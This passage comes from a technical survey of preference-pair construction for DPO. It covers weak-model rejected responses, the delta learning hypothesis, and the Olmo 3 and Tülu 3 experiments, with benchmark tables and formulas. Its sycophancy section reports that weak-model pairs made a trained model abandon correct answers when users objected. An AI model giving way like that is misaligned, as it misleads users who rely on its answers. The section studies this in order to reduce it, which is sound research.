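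$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_n}[R_t]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

This is negative whenever the weaker model is closer to the student than to the teacher, as we would expect if it is a smaller model from the student's family. In that case, the student learns on average to avoid what the weaker model writes.

The teacher still scores each token separately. The weak attempt at the baker's problem starts with "6 + 12". If the student gives the plus sign a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 1%, the reward is −2.3. If the student then gives "12" a probability of 95% and the teacher gives it 99%, the reward is +0.04. The student learns to avoid the wrong operation without becoming less likely to write "12" after it, whereas DPO would put both tokens in the rejected response.

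The table gives average scores on seven maths tests. The weaker model was the next smaller Qwen3 model in each case, such as Qwen3-0.6B for the 1.7-billion-parameter student:

| Student | Before training | Student writes all solutions | Weaker model writes some or all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | 35.7 | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 46.8 | 62.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 45.7 | 65.1 | 69.4 |
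| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 72.9 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 73.3 | 71.7 | 74.3 |

With thinking mode off, the weaker model's solutions added 4 to 8 points to a method that already worked well. With it on, ordinary distillation lowered all three maths averages, and the weaker model's solutions did little more than reverse that drop. Hwang and colleagues also chose the share of weak solutions for each row after seeing the test results, so a developer should expect somewhat smaller gains, but most of the other shares they tried also improved on ordinary distillation.

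The gain depended on the writer being weaker than the student. For Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, only solutions from Qwen3-0.6B helped. Solutions from larger models, including the teacher, left the student less accurate than its own solutions did. Hwang and colleagues also looked at the tokens whose probability fell the most during training. With Qwen3-0.6B as the writer, more of these were tokens that the weaker model preferred and the teacher didn't, which supports their explanation. Generating the weak solutions in advance also cut training time from 9 hours 19 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, not counting the time spent generating them.

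They also tried to make the student write worse solutions itself. The table shows its average on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, a science test and a coding test:

| Who wrote the solutions | Average |
|---|---|
| The student | 42.9 |
| The student at a higher temperature | 43.8 |
| The student, told to reason like a schoolchild | 43.9 |
| The student with three layers removed | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.3 |

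Rejected responses from a capable model pretending to be a schoolchild gave less than a third of the improvement that responses from a weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, did. A capable model told to reason badly may still choose most of its words as it normally would, whereas Qwen3-0.6B makes mistakes because it can't do better.

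## Using a weaker model's answers as rejected responses

A developer can have a stronger model write every chosen response and a weaker model write every rejected one, without checking any answers. This is one of the cheapest ways to build preference pairs. It improved Olmo 3's reasoning, even though further SFT on the stronger model's solutions made Olmo 3 worse. But the model being trained also learns other differences between the stronger and weaker models, such as answer length and how readily they back down when a user objects.

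### The procedure

The developer samples one response to each prompt from each of two models, usually from the same family. The larger model's response becomes the chosen one and the smaller model's becomes the rejected one. The method needs no answer key or judge, so it also works on prompts with no known answer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) simplified one recipe this way in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Dropping the GPT-4o judge saved about \$10,000, and writing the chosen responses with a 3-billion-parameter model cut the compute for generating data to about 6% of the original.

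The disadvantage is that many pairs don't contrast a right answer with a wrong one. The table uses the accuracies of two pairs of models and assumes that whether one model is right is independent of whether the other is:

| Chosen and rejected responses | Qwen2.5-3B over 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen3-32B over 0.6B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Right chosen, wrong rejected | 26% | 71% |
| Both right | 51% | 9% |
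| Both wrong | 8% | 17% |
| Wrong chosen, right rejected | 15% | 2% |

In practice, both models tend to solve the same easy problems, so the real shares would differ. But the first row always exceeds the last by the difference in the two models' accuracy, which is 11.5 points for the first pair and 69.1 for the second. Correct contrasts therefore outnumber reversed ones whenever the stronger model is more accurate.

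### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two responses the delta. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever measure the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_c)>\mu(x,y_r)$ for which two things hold:

- The chosen response is no better than what the student can already write, so SFT on it is useless or harmful.
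- Preference training on the pair makes the student better than the chosen response.

The hypothesis doesn't claim that every difference in quality helps.

Geng's group removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. That model averaged 57.8 on eight benchmarks before training, 54.0 after SFT on the remaining chosen responses, and 59.0 after DPO on the remaining pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, averaging 63.9 before training, 56.1 after SFT, and 64.5 after DPO.

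They then tested the idea on a quality they could count, the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before training:

| Training | Sections in the chosen response | Sections in the rejected response | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | n/a | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | n/a | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | n/a | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
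| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

SFT on responses with three sections reduced the number of sections, but DPO on pairs where a three-section response was preferred to a two-section one increased it to 81. The model made almost every word a heading. This supports the hypothesis but also shows a danger of the method, because the pairs don't indicate how many sections are enough.

The second controlled experiment used general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. The larger model then trained on these pairs, so no chosen response was better than what it could already produce:

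| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | MATH | Average on eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 43.0 | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own responses | 82.9 | 42.2 | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own responses over the smaller model's | 84.2 | 43.5 | 64.3 |
| DPO, the smaller model's responses over its own | 83.4 | 42.3 | 63.2 |

The gains are small, since half a point on GSM8K is about seven problems. But reversing the pairs lowered the average, so the improvement probably wasn't a general effect of running DPO.

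### Why the difference can be enough

In these pairs, the label depends only on which model wrote the response. Let $q_c(y\mid x)$ and $q_r(y\mid x)$ be the probabilities that the writers of the chosen and rejected responses give to a response. If each model wrote one of two responses, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{q_c(y_1\mid x)}{q_r(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{q_c(y_2\mid x)}{q_r(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

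This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log(q_c/q_r)$ as the reward. In the original derivation of DPO, the best policy is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Here that gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q_c(y\mid x)}{q_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the two writers solve the baker's problem 60% and 40% of the time and don't differ otherwise. The ratio is 1.5 for right answers and 0.67 for wrong ones. A student that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. With $\beta=1$, training raises these odds to 9 to 1, so the student is then right 90% of the time, although the better writer is right only 60% of the time. Reversing the labels would lower the student to 64%. A smaller $\beta$ raises the ratio to a higher power, which moves the student further in the same direction.

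Real training uses a limited sample and stops before reaching this optimum, but the formula shows why the student can outperform both models that wrote the responses. The ratio also reflects every difference between those two models, including differences unrelated to correctness.

Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple classifier that puts a boundary between two classes. The true labels come from a vector $\theta^*$, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its own vector and $\theta^*$. Two teachers label random points, and training makes the student favour the better teacher's label $y_c$ over the worse teacher's $y_r$. For each point $x$, the student's own prediction cancels and the update is $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. Points on which the teachers agree therefore have no effect. Averaged over all points, the update is

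$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(\theta_c-\theta_r)$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the teachers' vectors, scaled to length one. The better teacher's vector lies closer to $\theta^*$, so the difference always has a component that points towards $\theta^*$, even if both teachers are poor. The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. It does harm only when it lines up with the student's own errors, which seldom happens in a space with thousands of dimensions, because two random directions there are almost perpendicular.

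In the paper's example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student. But for typical teachers in a very high-dimensional space, the same geometry gives a peak of only about 80.2%, after which accuracy declines. If training never stopped, the student would end up at about 57%, worse than either teacher. The decline should be less extreme with DPO because each pair's weight shrinks during training, but stopping at the right time still matters.

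The proof also assumes the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, but language models learn from similar text and share many mistakes. Suppose the stronger teacher often leaves out the baker's sale, as the student does, while the weaker one usually makes a mistake before that step. Training on these pairs could then make the student more likely to leave out the sale.

### Matching a recipe that used GPT-4o

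Tülu 3 is an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. For its preference data, strong models answered about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint but replaced the responses and scores with pairs written by small models. The table also gives the accuracy of the model that wrote the chosen responses:

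| Preference data | GSM8K, chosen writer | GSM8K, student | MATH, chosen writer | MATH, student | Student's average on eleven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 76.0 | n/a | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | several models | 84.2 | several models | 42.6 | 63.0 |

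The pairs from Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did about as well as the Tülu 3 data. They also matched an existing recipe on a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, averaging 55.0 to the recipe's 54.8.

All three models that wrote chosen responses were better at MATH than the student, so the student may simply have learned from better solutions. The MATH results therefore don't show that a student can learn from weaker models. GSM8K is a fairer test because Qwen2.5-1.5B scored almost ten points below the student there. Training on its pairs still raised the student's score by 3.8 points.

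Model size was a good substitute for the judge. When GPT-4o relabelled the best set of pairs, it agreed with the original labels 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels.

Geng's group also paired all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in every combination. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student's average rose as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered much less once they were about as good as the student's own. *Decomposing the Delta*, covered in the next section, breaks the quality gap into parts.

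Two of the 21 combinations left the student worse than before. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both kinds of response fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this likelihood displacement does more harm when even the rejected responses are much better than the student's, because DPO is then suppressing good answers. A developer should therefore generate the rejected responses with a model that is weaker than the student, not just weaker than the model that wrote the chosen ones.

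### Olmo 3's reasoning pairs

Geng and several co-authors also worked on Olmo 3, which applied the method to long reasoning traces. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen traces and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, both in thinking mode. According to the *Olmo 3* announcement, this closely follows the recipe for SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face. Using a judge to select the pairs would have required traces from a varied pool of models, and few open models provided them.

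The team filtered the chosen responses by topic and removed those that mentioned another model's identity. They left the rejected responses unfiltered because they thought errors in them might provide useful contrast. Only about a tenth of the 200,000 prompts were maths problems, and the rest covered code, science, chat, safety and other subjects.

The main ablation started from a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model. It compared DPO with further SFT on the chosen traces:

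| Test | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Student before | After SFT on chosen traces | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| GPQA | 64.7 | 27.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
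| Average on ten tests | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

SFT on the chosen traces lowered the score on all ten tests, while DPO on the same traces paired with rejected ones raised it on seven. The team thinks imitation no longer helped because the student had already learned from better traces. But Qwen3-32B outscored the student on every test, and SFT on a stronger model's responses did help in Geng's earlier experiments. A learning rate too high for this late stage could also explain the drop.

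The ablation for reasoning traces included no other source of rejected responses, so it shows that contrast with a weak model helped, but not that the weak model's traces worked better than the student's own failures would have.

DPO also raised Olmo 3's chance of solving an AIME problem at least once, even with 32 attempts. When Tu and colleagues trained a model on its own solutions, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts barely changed on most tests. Olmo 3's chosen traces came from a stronger model, so they could include solutions that Olmo 3 would not have found itself.

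The gains lasted through RL. *Olmo 3* reports these averages on ten tests, with RL limited to 1,000 steps and one run of each evaluation:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 |

After RL, both starting points led to about the same scores on tasks that RL targeted directly, such as the Omega maths test. Starting from the DPO model still gave higher scores on tests that RL didn't improve, including chat.

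### A judge with too many good answers

The Olmo 3 team also trained an Instruct version that answers without a long reasoning trace. They tried to update an older method, in which a GPT model scores answers from a pool of models, by using better models and a newer judge, GPT-4.1. The new preference pairs worked no better than the old ones. The team suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, leaving little contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

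They therefore made the rejected responses worse. First they made sure that the answers to every prompt included some from weak models, and then they always rejected the answer with the lowest score:

| Preference pairs | Average on nine tests | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 |
| Older pairs, from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 71.3 | 55.6 |
| New judged pairs | 55.4 | 72.2 | 51.2 |
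| New judged pairs, weak models always in the pool | 56.3 | 71.6 | 50.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 |
| Weak-model pairs only | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 |
| Weak-model and judged pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 |

The two changes raised the average score by 2.0 points but the MATH score by only 0.4. Training on the weak-model pairs, which again came from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, gave a MATH score 6.5 points higher than training on the best judged pairs. The two sets of pairs used different models for both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the size of the quality gap may not explain the difference.

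Combining weak-model pairs with judged pairs gave the best average score, but more than two thirds of the gain over weak-model pairs alone came from BIG-Bench Hard. The judged pairs added little to the maths scores.

Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring response makes a poor rejected one, with results getting worse when they drew dozens or hundreds of samples from one model. The Olmo 3 judge compared answers from different models, so rejecting the worst answer may not contradict their finding.

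More pairs didn't always help either. Scores on chat and on a set of logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 weak-model pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising. Adding more programming prompts lowered scores on programming tests. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate.

### Where scores fell

In *Olmo 3*'s own evaluation, DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter Think model's scores on six benchmarks. MATH fell by 2.0 points, and two instruction-following tests, IFEval and IFBench, fell by 2.0 and 1.7. The other three drops were 0.4 points or less. In the 32-billion-parameter model, IFBench fell from 37.0 to 34.4, and IFEval fell by 3.3 points in one table and 1.4 in another.

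Liu and colleagues provide a useful check, since they retested the Olmo 3 checkpoints and used the same pairs for Instella-MoE. DPO at first lowered Instella-MoE's accuracy, until they switched off the mechanisms that spread work across its sub-networks. The same recipe caused no such drop on a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token), so the problem seems to have come from the architecture and not from the pairs. The table shows the final DPO run:

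| Test | Olmo 3 7B, own evaluation | Olmo 3 7B, retested | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 → 74.6 | 75.2 → 75.3 | 77.5 → 77.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 | 43.0 → 45.9 | 48.7 → 53.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 → 50.6 | 46.7 → 45.2 | 40.9 → 46.8 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 | 81.9 → 77.3 | 81.5 → 77.1 |
| Average on twelve tests | 70.4 → 72.7 | 69.3 → 69.8 | 71.6 → 72.7 |

The benefit of DPO is much less certain than Olmo 3's own figures suggest. On the same twelve benchmarks, DPO added 2.3 points in Olmo 3's evaluation but 0.5 in the other team's, where the five-point gain on AIME 2024 almost disappeared. The two teams' set-ups clearly differ, most of all on LiveCodeBench.

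IFEval scores fell in every case. This may be because the stronger and weaker models differed less on IFEval than on any other test in the main ablation, by 25 points compared with 69 on AIME 2024. The pairs may therefore have contained a much weaker signal about following instructions than about reasoning. RL later raised IFEval scores above their SFT level in all three models, though Liu's group needed a separate RL run for instruction following.

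### Length

Larger models tend to write longer answers, so a student can widen the margin by writing more. In a fifth of Olmo 3 Instruct's unfiltered weak-model pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The figure for the judged pairs was 538 tokens. Their chosen responses were also longer because language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers.

The team filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two responses in each pair differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They didn't apply this filter to the maths pairs or to the Think model, since longer answers usually help with reasoning. Some of the gains on AIME and MATH may come from the student writing longer answers. The team doesn't report a comparison at equal length for the reasoning model, which would show how much.

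The filter lowered the Instruct model's scores on AIME and MATH after DPO, but the model ended up better after RL. RL training was also steadier when it started from the filtered checkpoint. The team suggests that a concise model makes better use of the tokens allowed per response during RL, which were limited to 8,000 for the smaller model.

### Sycophancy

The models that write the chosen and rejected responses can also differ in ways that are harder to see in the pairs than length. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced an increase in sycophancy to Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO stage. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then objected with one of eleven messages such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter model changed its correct answer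 to a wrong one 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after RL.

About half of the DPO data were weak-model pairs, and most of the rest were judged pairs. When Blank and colleagues trained on each kind separately, judged pairs gave a rate of 21% and weak-model pairs gave at least 35% (38% in a results table). SFT on the chosen responses gave 21%, so most of the increase depended on the contrast with the rejected responses.

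Qwen3-32B gives way to these objections 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. According to the formula for DPO's best policy, the student learns from the ratio of the two writers' probabilities, so Blank and colleagues expected its sycophancy to depend on $\ln(s_c/s_r)$, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the writers' rates. They trained students on 15 pairs of writers and found that this quantity explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2=0.76$). Here are eight of the pairs:

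| Writer of chosen over writer of rejected | $s_c$ | $s_r$ | $\ln(s_c/s_r)$ | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-14B | 13.6% | 5.3% | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-4B | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.7 | 29.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B over OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B over Llama-3.2-3B | 44.9% | 26.3% | 0.5 | 13.8% |
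| Llama-3.2-3B over Llama-3.2-1B | 26.3% | 24.2% | 0.1 | 21.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B over OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The smaller OLMo 2 model is more sycophantic than the larger one, and the student became more sycophantic when trained to prefer the smaller model's responses but not the larger model's. The effect therefore isn't simply a result of learning from a larger model. But the difference between two models' rates of sycophancy only loosely predicts how much the student's rate changes. Llama-3.2-3B and 1B have almost the same rates, yet their pairs raised the student's rate by more than nine points.

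Reversing the original labels cut the student's sycophancy to 0.6%, but it isn't a usable remedy because it also reduced the student's accuracy on MMLU from 56% to 39%. Accuracy fell partly because many responses no longer contained an answer that the test could parse.

The pairs themselves look harmless. Only 4% have more than one turn, and the researchers found 11 in which a user corrects a fact. The model never gives up a correct answer in those 11. A language-model judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one response accepted a false premise, it was usually the rejected one.

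Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by filtering the preference pairs. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between their responses, measured inside the model, matched the change that DPO had caused, but removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs didn't help. They also used another method to select the 25,000 pairs that should have encouraged sycophancy most, but these had almost the same effect as a random 25,000. The signal seems to be spread across the whole dataset. Random subsets of 10,000 weak-model pairs raised the sycophancy rate only to 14%, while 75,000 were enough to match the full DPO stage.

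The result depends on how the user objects. When the objection named a particular wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, which left almost no room for an increase, and 96.7% after DPO. On a second student, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, weak-model pairs raised the rate from 11% to 27% for objections that named no option but lowered it from 71% to 60% for objections that named one. Tülu 3's original judged pairs lowered both rates.

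Blank and colleagues trained only instruct models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, none of which wrote long reasoning traces, and tested them only on short answers to factual questions. Olmo 3 Think's pairs came from the same two Qwen3 models in thinking mode, so it could have the same problem. But a model that reasons before it replies might be better at defending a correct answer.

One recommendation is to use writers with similar levels of sycophancy, or to have a judge select responses from a large pool. Using a judge may lower maths performance. In Olmo 3's comparison, training on the best judge-selected pairs gave a MATH score of 72.6, compared with 79.1 for weak-model pairs.

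## How close the rejected response should be to the chosen one

Olmo 3's weak-model pairs have a very wide quality gap, yet in other experiments, nearly correct solutions worked better as rejected responses than obvious failures. Some researchers argue that subtle errors teach a finer distinction, while others argue that a larger gap gives a clearer signal. Much of the disagreement arises because a "hard" rejected response can mean one that is close to the chosen response in quality, close to it in wording, or likely to come from the model being trained. Most experiments change more than one of these properties at once, and many change the chosen responses too.

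### Three distances

- **Judged quality** is how much higher a judge, reward model or marking scheme scores the chosen response. This is the quality gap.
- **Overlap of text** is how much wording the two responses share. Edit distance measures it directly, and the CHES score measures something similar inside the model.
- **Likelihood under the policy** is how probable the model finds the rejected response. The average log-probability per token is a convenient measure because it allows for length.

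A rejected response can easily be close to the chosen one by one of these measures and far from it by another. The step "18 − 93 = 60 left" has the same layout as "72 − 45 = 27 left", but a judge would score it far lower and a competent model would hardly ever write it. The solution about a baker's dozen might score well with a judge while sharing little text with the correct one. The solution that leaves out the sale is likely if the model often makes that mistake, regardless of how a judge would score it.

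The sources of rejected responses tend to fall as follows:

| Rejected response | Judged quality | Overlap with chosen response | Likelihood under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own failure, picked at random | Varies widely | Low to moderate | High |
| Model's own failure, picked as nearly correct | Close | Often high | High |
| Correct solution with one altered step | Close, unless the judge catches the error | Very high | High except around the error |
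| Output of a generator trained to err | Close, by the reward model used in training | Often low | Depends on the two models |
| Weak model's attempt | Usually far below | Usually low | Often low, higher within a model family |

Di and colleagues' reward model placed sampled failures much further from correct solutions than it placed their generator's output, even though the target models wrote the sampled failures themselves. Lu and colleagues' hard negative, the notebook solution, is right until the last subtraction, so its wording is close to the correct solution's too. In *Olmo 3*, the stronger model's responses are also longer than the weaker model's, which reduces overlap.

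On chat data, *Less is More* (2025) compares the gap in an external reward model's scores with the implicit margin, which is the margin $M$ in DPO's loss, measured with a model already trained by DPO. The two correlate only weakly, so a judge's scores are a poor predictor of the policy's margin. Some pairs with a high implicit margin have a strongly negative score gap, meaning that the reward model prefers the response labelled as rejected.

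Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that earlier work recommended both large external margins and small implicit ones. The same pair can therefore look useful by one rule and useless by the other. They combine the two into a score:

$$M_{AP}=|r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)|-|\beta\Delta_c-\beta\Delta_r|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta\Delta$ is the implicit reward. A pair's selection score is high when the reward model scores its two responses very differently and the policy hasn't yet learned that difference. Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest selection scores gave better chat results than selecting by either reward's margin alone.

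The absolute values help keep mislabelled pairs from being overvalued. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the policy's implicit margin favoured the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins gives 11.7, which would make the pair look extremely valuable. The formula gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Unlike the likelihood distance in the list above, the implicit margin measures how far training has already separated the two responses, so it's zero for every pair at the start of DPO.

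### Near misses among short answers

The strongest claim for near misses comes from Hamdan and Yuret, who report that one wrong example can improve accuracy ten times as much as one right example. They train one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones, using ordinary SFT instead of the DPO loss, then compare the two copies' log-likelihoods for each option. This is closely related to DPO, whose best policy also depends on the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, but here each copy only learns to imitate, and neither has to generate an answer.

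The tenfold figure applies to a short stretch of training. Going from 64 to 128 wrong examples raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the ARC science questions by nearly 15 points, while doubling the right examples added less than one point on average. Over the full set of 6,615 questions, right examples added 6.3 points and wrong ones added a further 14.9, which is still about 2.4 times as much.

Part of this gain may come from learning how test writers make up wrong options. The wrong options in the test are the same kind as those in the training set, so a copy trained on such options should be good at recognising them. Replacing the copy trained on right answers with the untrained model gave a similar learning curve, which fits this explanation. Hamdan and Yuret think the wrong examples unlock knowledge the model already had, and their experiments don't rule that out.

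The "near misses" in this experiment are random wrong options from the same question. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, built rejected responses for DPO in the same way but call them random negatives. They used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, and had models write the answer instead of picking a letter. The chosen response was the correct option's text and the rejected response was one of the other three. They report these exact-match scores:

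| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 56.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 77.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 |

DPO did worse than SFT on two of the three models. Tanna and Jindal blame the arbitrary wrong options and suggest that wrong answers more easily confused with the right one would work better for models with strong medical knowledge, but they didn't test this. Training too hard is another possible cause. The DPO loss fell to about 0.07 for Phi-3-mini and 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B, which corresponds to margins of roughly 2.7 and 3.5. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, the log-probability changes for the chosen and rejected answers must have differed by about 27 and 35. If a chosen answer starts at a log-probability of −10, it can rise by at most 10, so most of the difference would have to come from lowering the rejected answer's log-probability.

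The scores also call for caution because the DPO results come from single runs and the paper's measures are inconsistent. An answer that matches the reference exactly has a word overlap of 1, so average overlap can't be lower than the exact-match rate. Yet the paper reports an overlap of 0.145 and an exact-match rate of 0.680 for Phi-3-mini after SFT. DPO didn't beat SFT on word overlap for any of the three models.

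Both experiments use answer options or very short answers, so neither tests a long solution in which one step goes wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a method that samples two solutions to a maths problem. If one is right and the other wrong, the method uses them as an ordinary pair. If both are wrong, it shows the model one failed solution and the correct answer, asks for a corrected solution, and pairs the two solutions. It keeps a correction only if the model can reach the answer again from the correction's reasoning alone.

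For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the average on five tests from 17.9 to 22.2. Ordinary pairs reached 21.7 with two samples per problem and 20.7 with sixteen. The half-point lead over two samples is about as large as the variation between runs. Corrected pairs were also probably a small part of the data, since the method trained on 6,197 pairs, compared with 5,246 from two samples alone.

The decline with more samples may have little to do with closeness, because extra sampling made the chosen responses worse as well as making the pairs more distant. Human graders found that 28% of the solutions the verifier accepted were false positives when a problem needed two attempts to yield a pair, and 49% when it needed five to eight.

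### Wider gaps from better chosen responses

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the quality gap on long maths solutions. They trained Nemotron-8B with DPO and always took the rejected responses from s1-3B, a small reasoning model. The chosen responses came from six models of different sizes. A language-model judge rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence, which is whether each step follows from the previous one. The table gives the average gap in step coherence, along with each writer's own test scores:

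| Writer of the chosen responses | Gap in step coherence | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA (science and maths theorems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 18.5 | 51.4 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 34.8 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 55.0 | 65.9 |
| Nemotron-8B (the student) | 2.01 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 60.4 | 63.2 |

As the models writing the chosen responses got stronger, the student's maths results barely changed, but its science and programming results improved steadily. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. However, they widened the gap by improving the chosen responses, so the student may simply have learned from better responses. None of the writing models beat the student on AIME 2024, but the two largest were well ahead of it on TheoremQA. The student therefore improved most in areas where the writing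 models outperformed it, even though the training problems were all maths.

Even the narrowest gap helped with maths. DPO with s1-7B's solutions as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected gave results similar to DPO on DeepSeek-R1 solutions with checked answers, although SFT on s1-7B's solutions made the student worse. This extends Geng and colleagues' finding from instruct models to long reasoning.

### Does the pair need a right answer?

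Lee and colleagues also varied correctness while using one model, Nemotron-4B, to generate both responses to 3,500 problems. They tried all four combinations of right and wrong responses. Each raised the student's maths average from its starting value of about 71.1, even when the chosen response was wrong and the rejected one was right. The average was highest, at 73.0, when the chosen response was right and the rejected one was wrong, and lowest, at 71.9, when both were wrong.

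They conclude that most of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. That doesn't easily explain why reversed pairs, which prefer wrong solutions to right ones, also help. If right solutions also tend to have better reasoning, preferring the wrong ones should teach worse reasoning. When opposite labels both help, the gain they share probably comes from something else, such as practice on this kind of text or the choice of checkpoint. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which can turn random variation into an apparent gain. The differences between combinations are better evidence of how much correctness matters, and they are at most 1.1 points.

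In their third experiment, Lee and colleagues took 16,500 pairs, with chosen responses from s1-32B and rejected ones from s1-3B, and ranked them by the size of the gap in each of the five qualities. Whichever quality they ranked by, training on the top 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of the full set's 60% on hard maths. This shows that 5,000 pairs can be enough, but they didn't test 5,000 random pairs, so we can't tell whether the widest gaps are best. They recommend selecting pairs by step coherence, but when they selected 1,000 pairs, 87% of those picked for step coherence were also picked for overall strategy, so the effects of the two are hard to tell apart.

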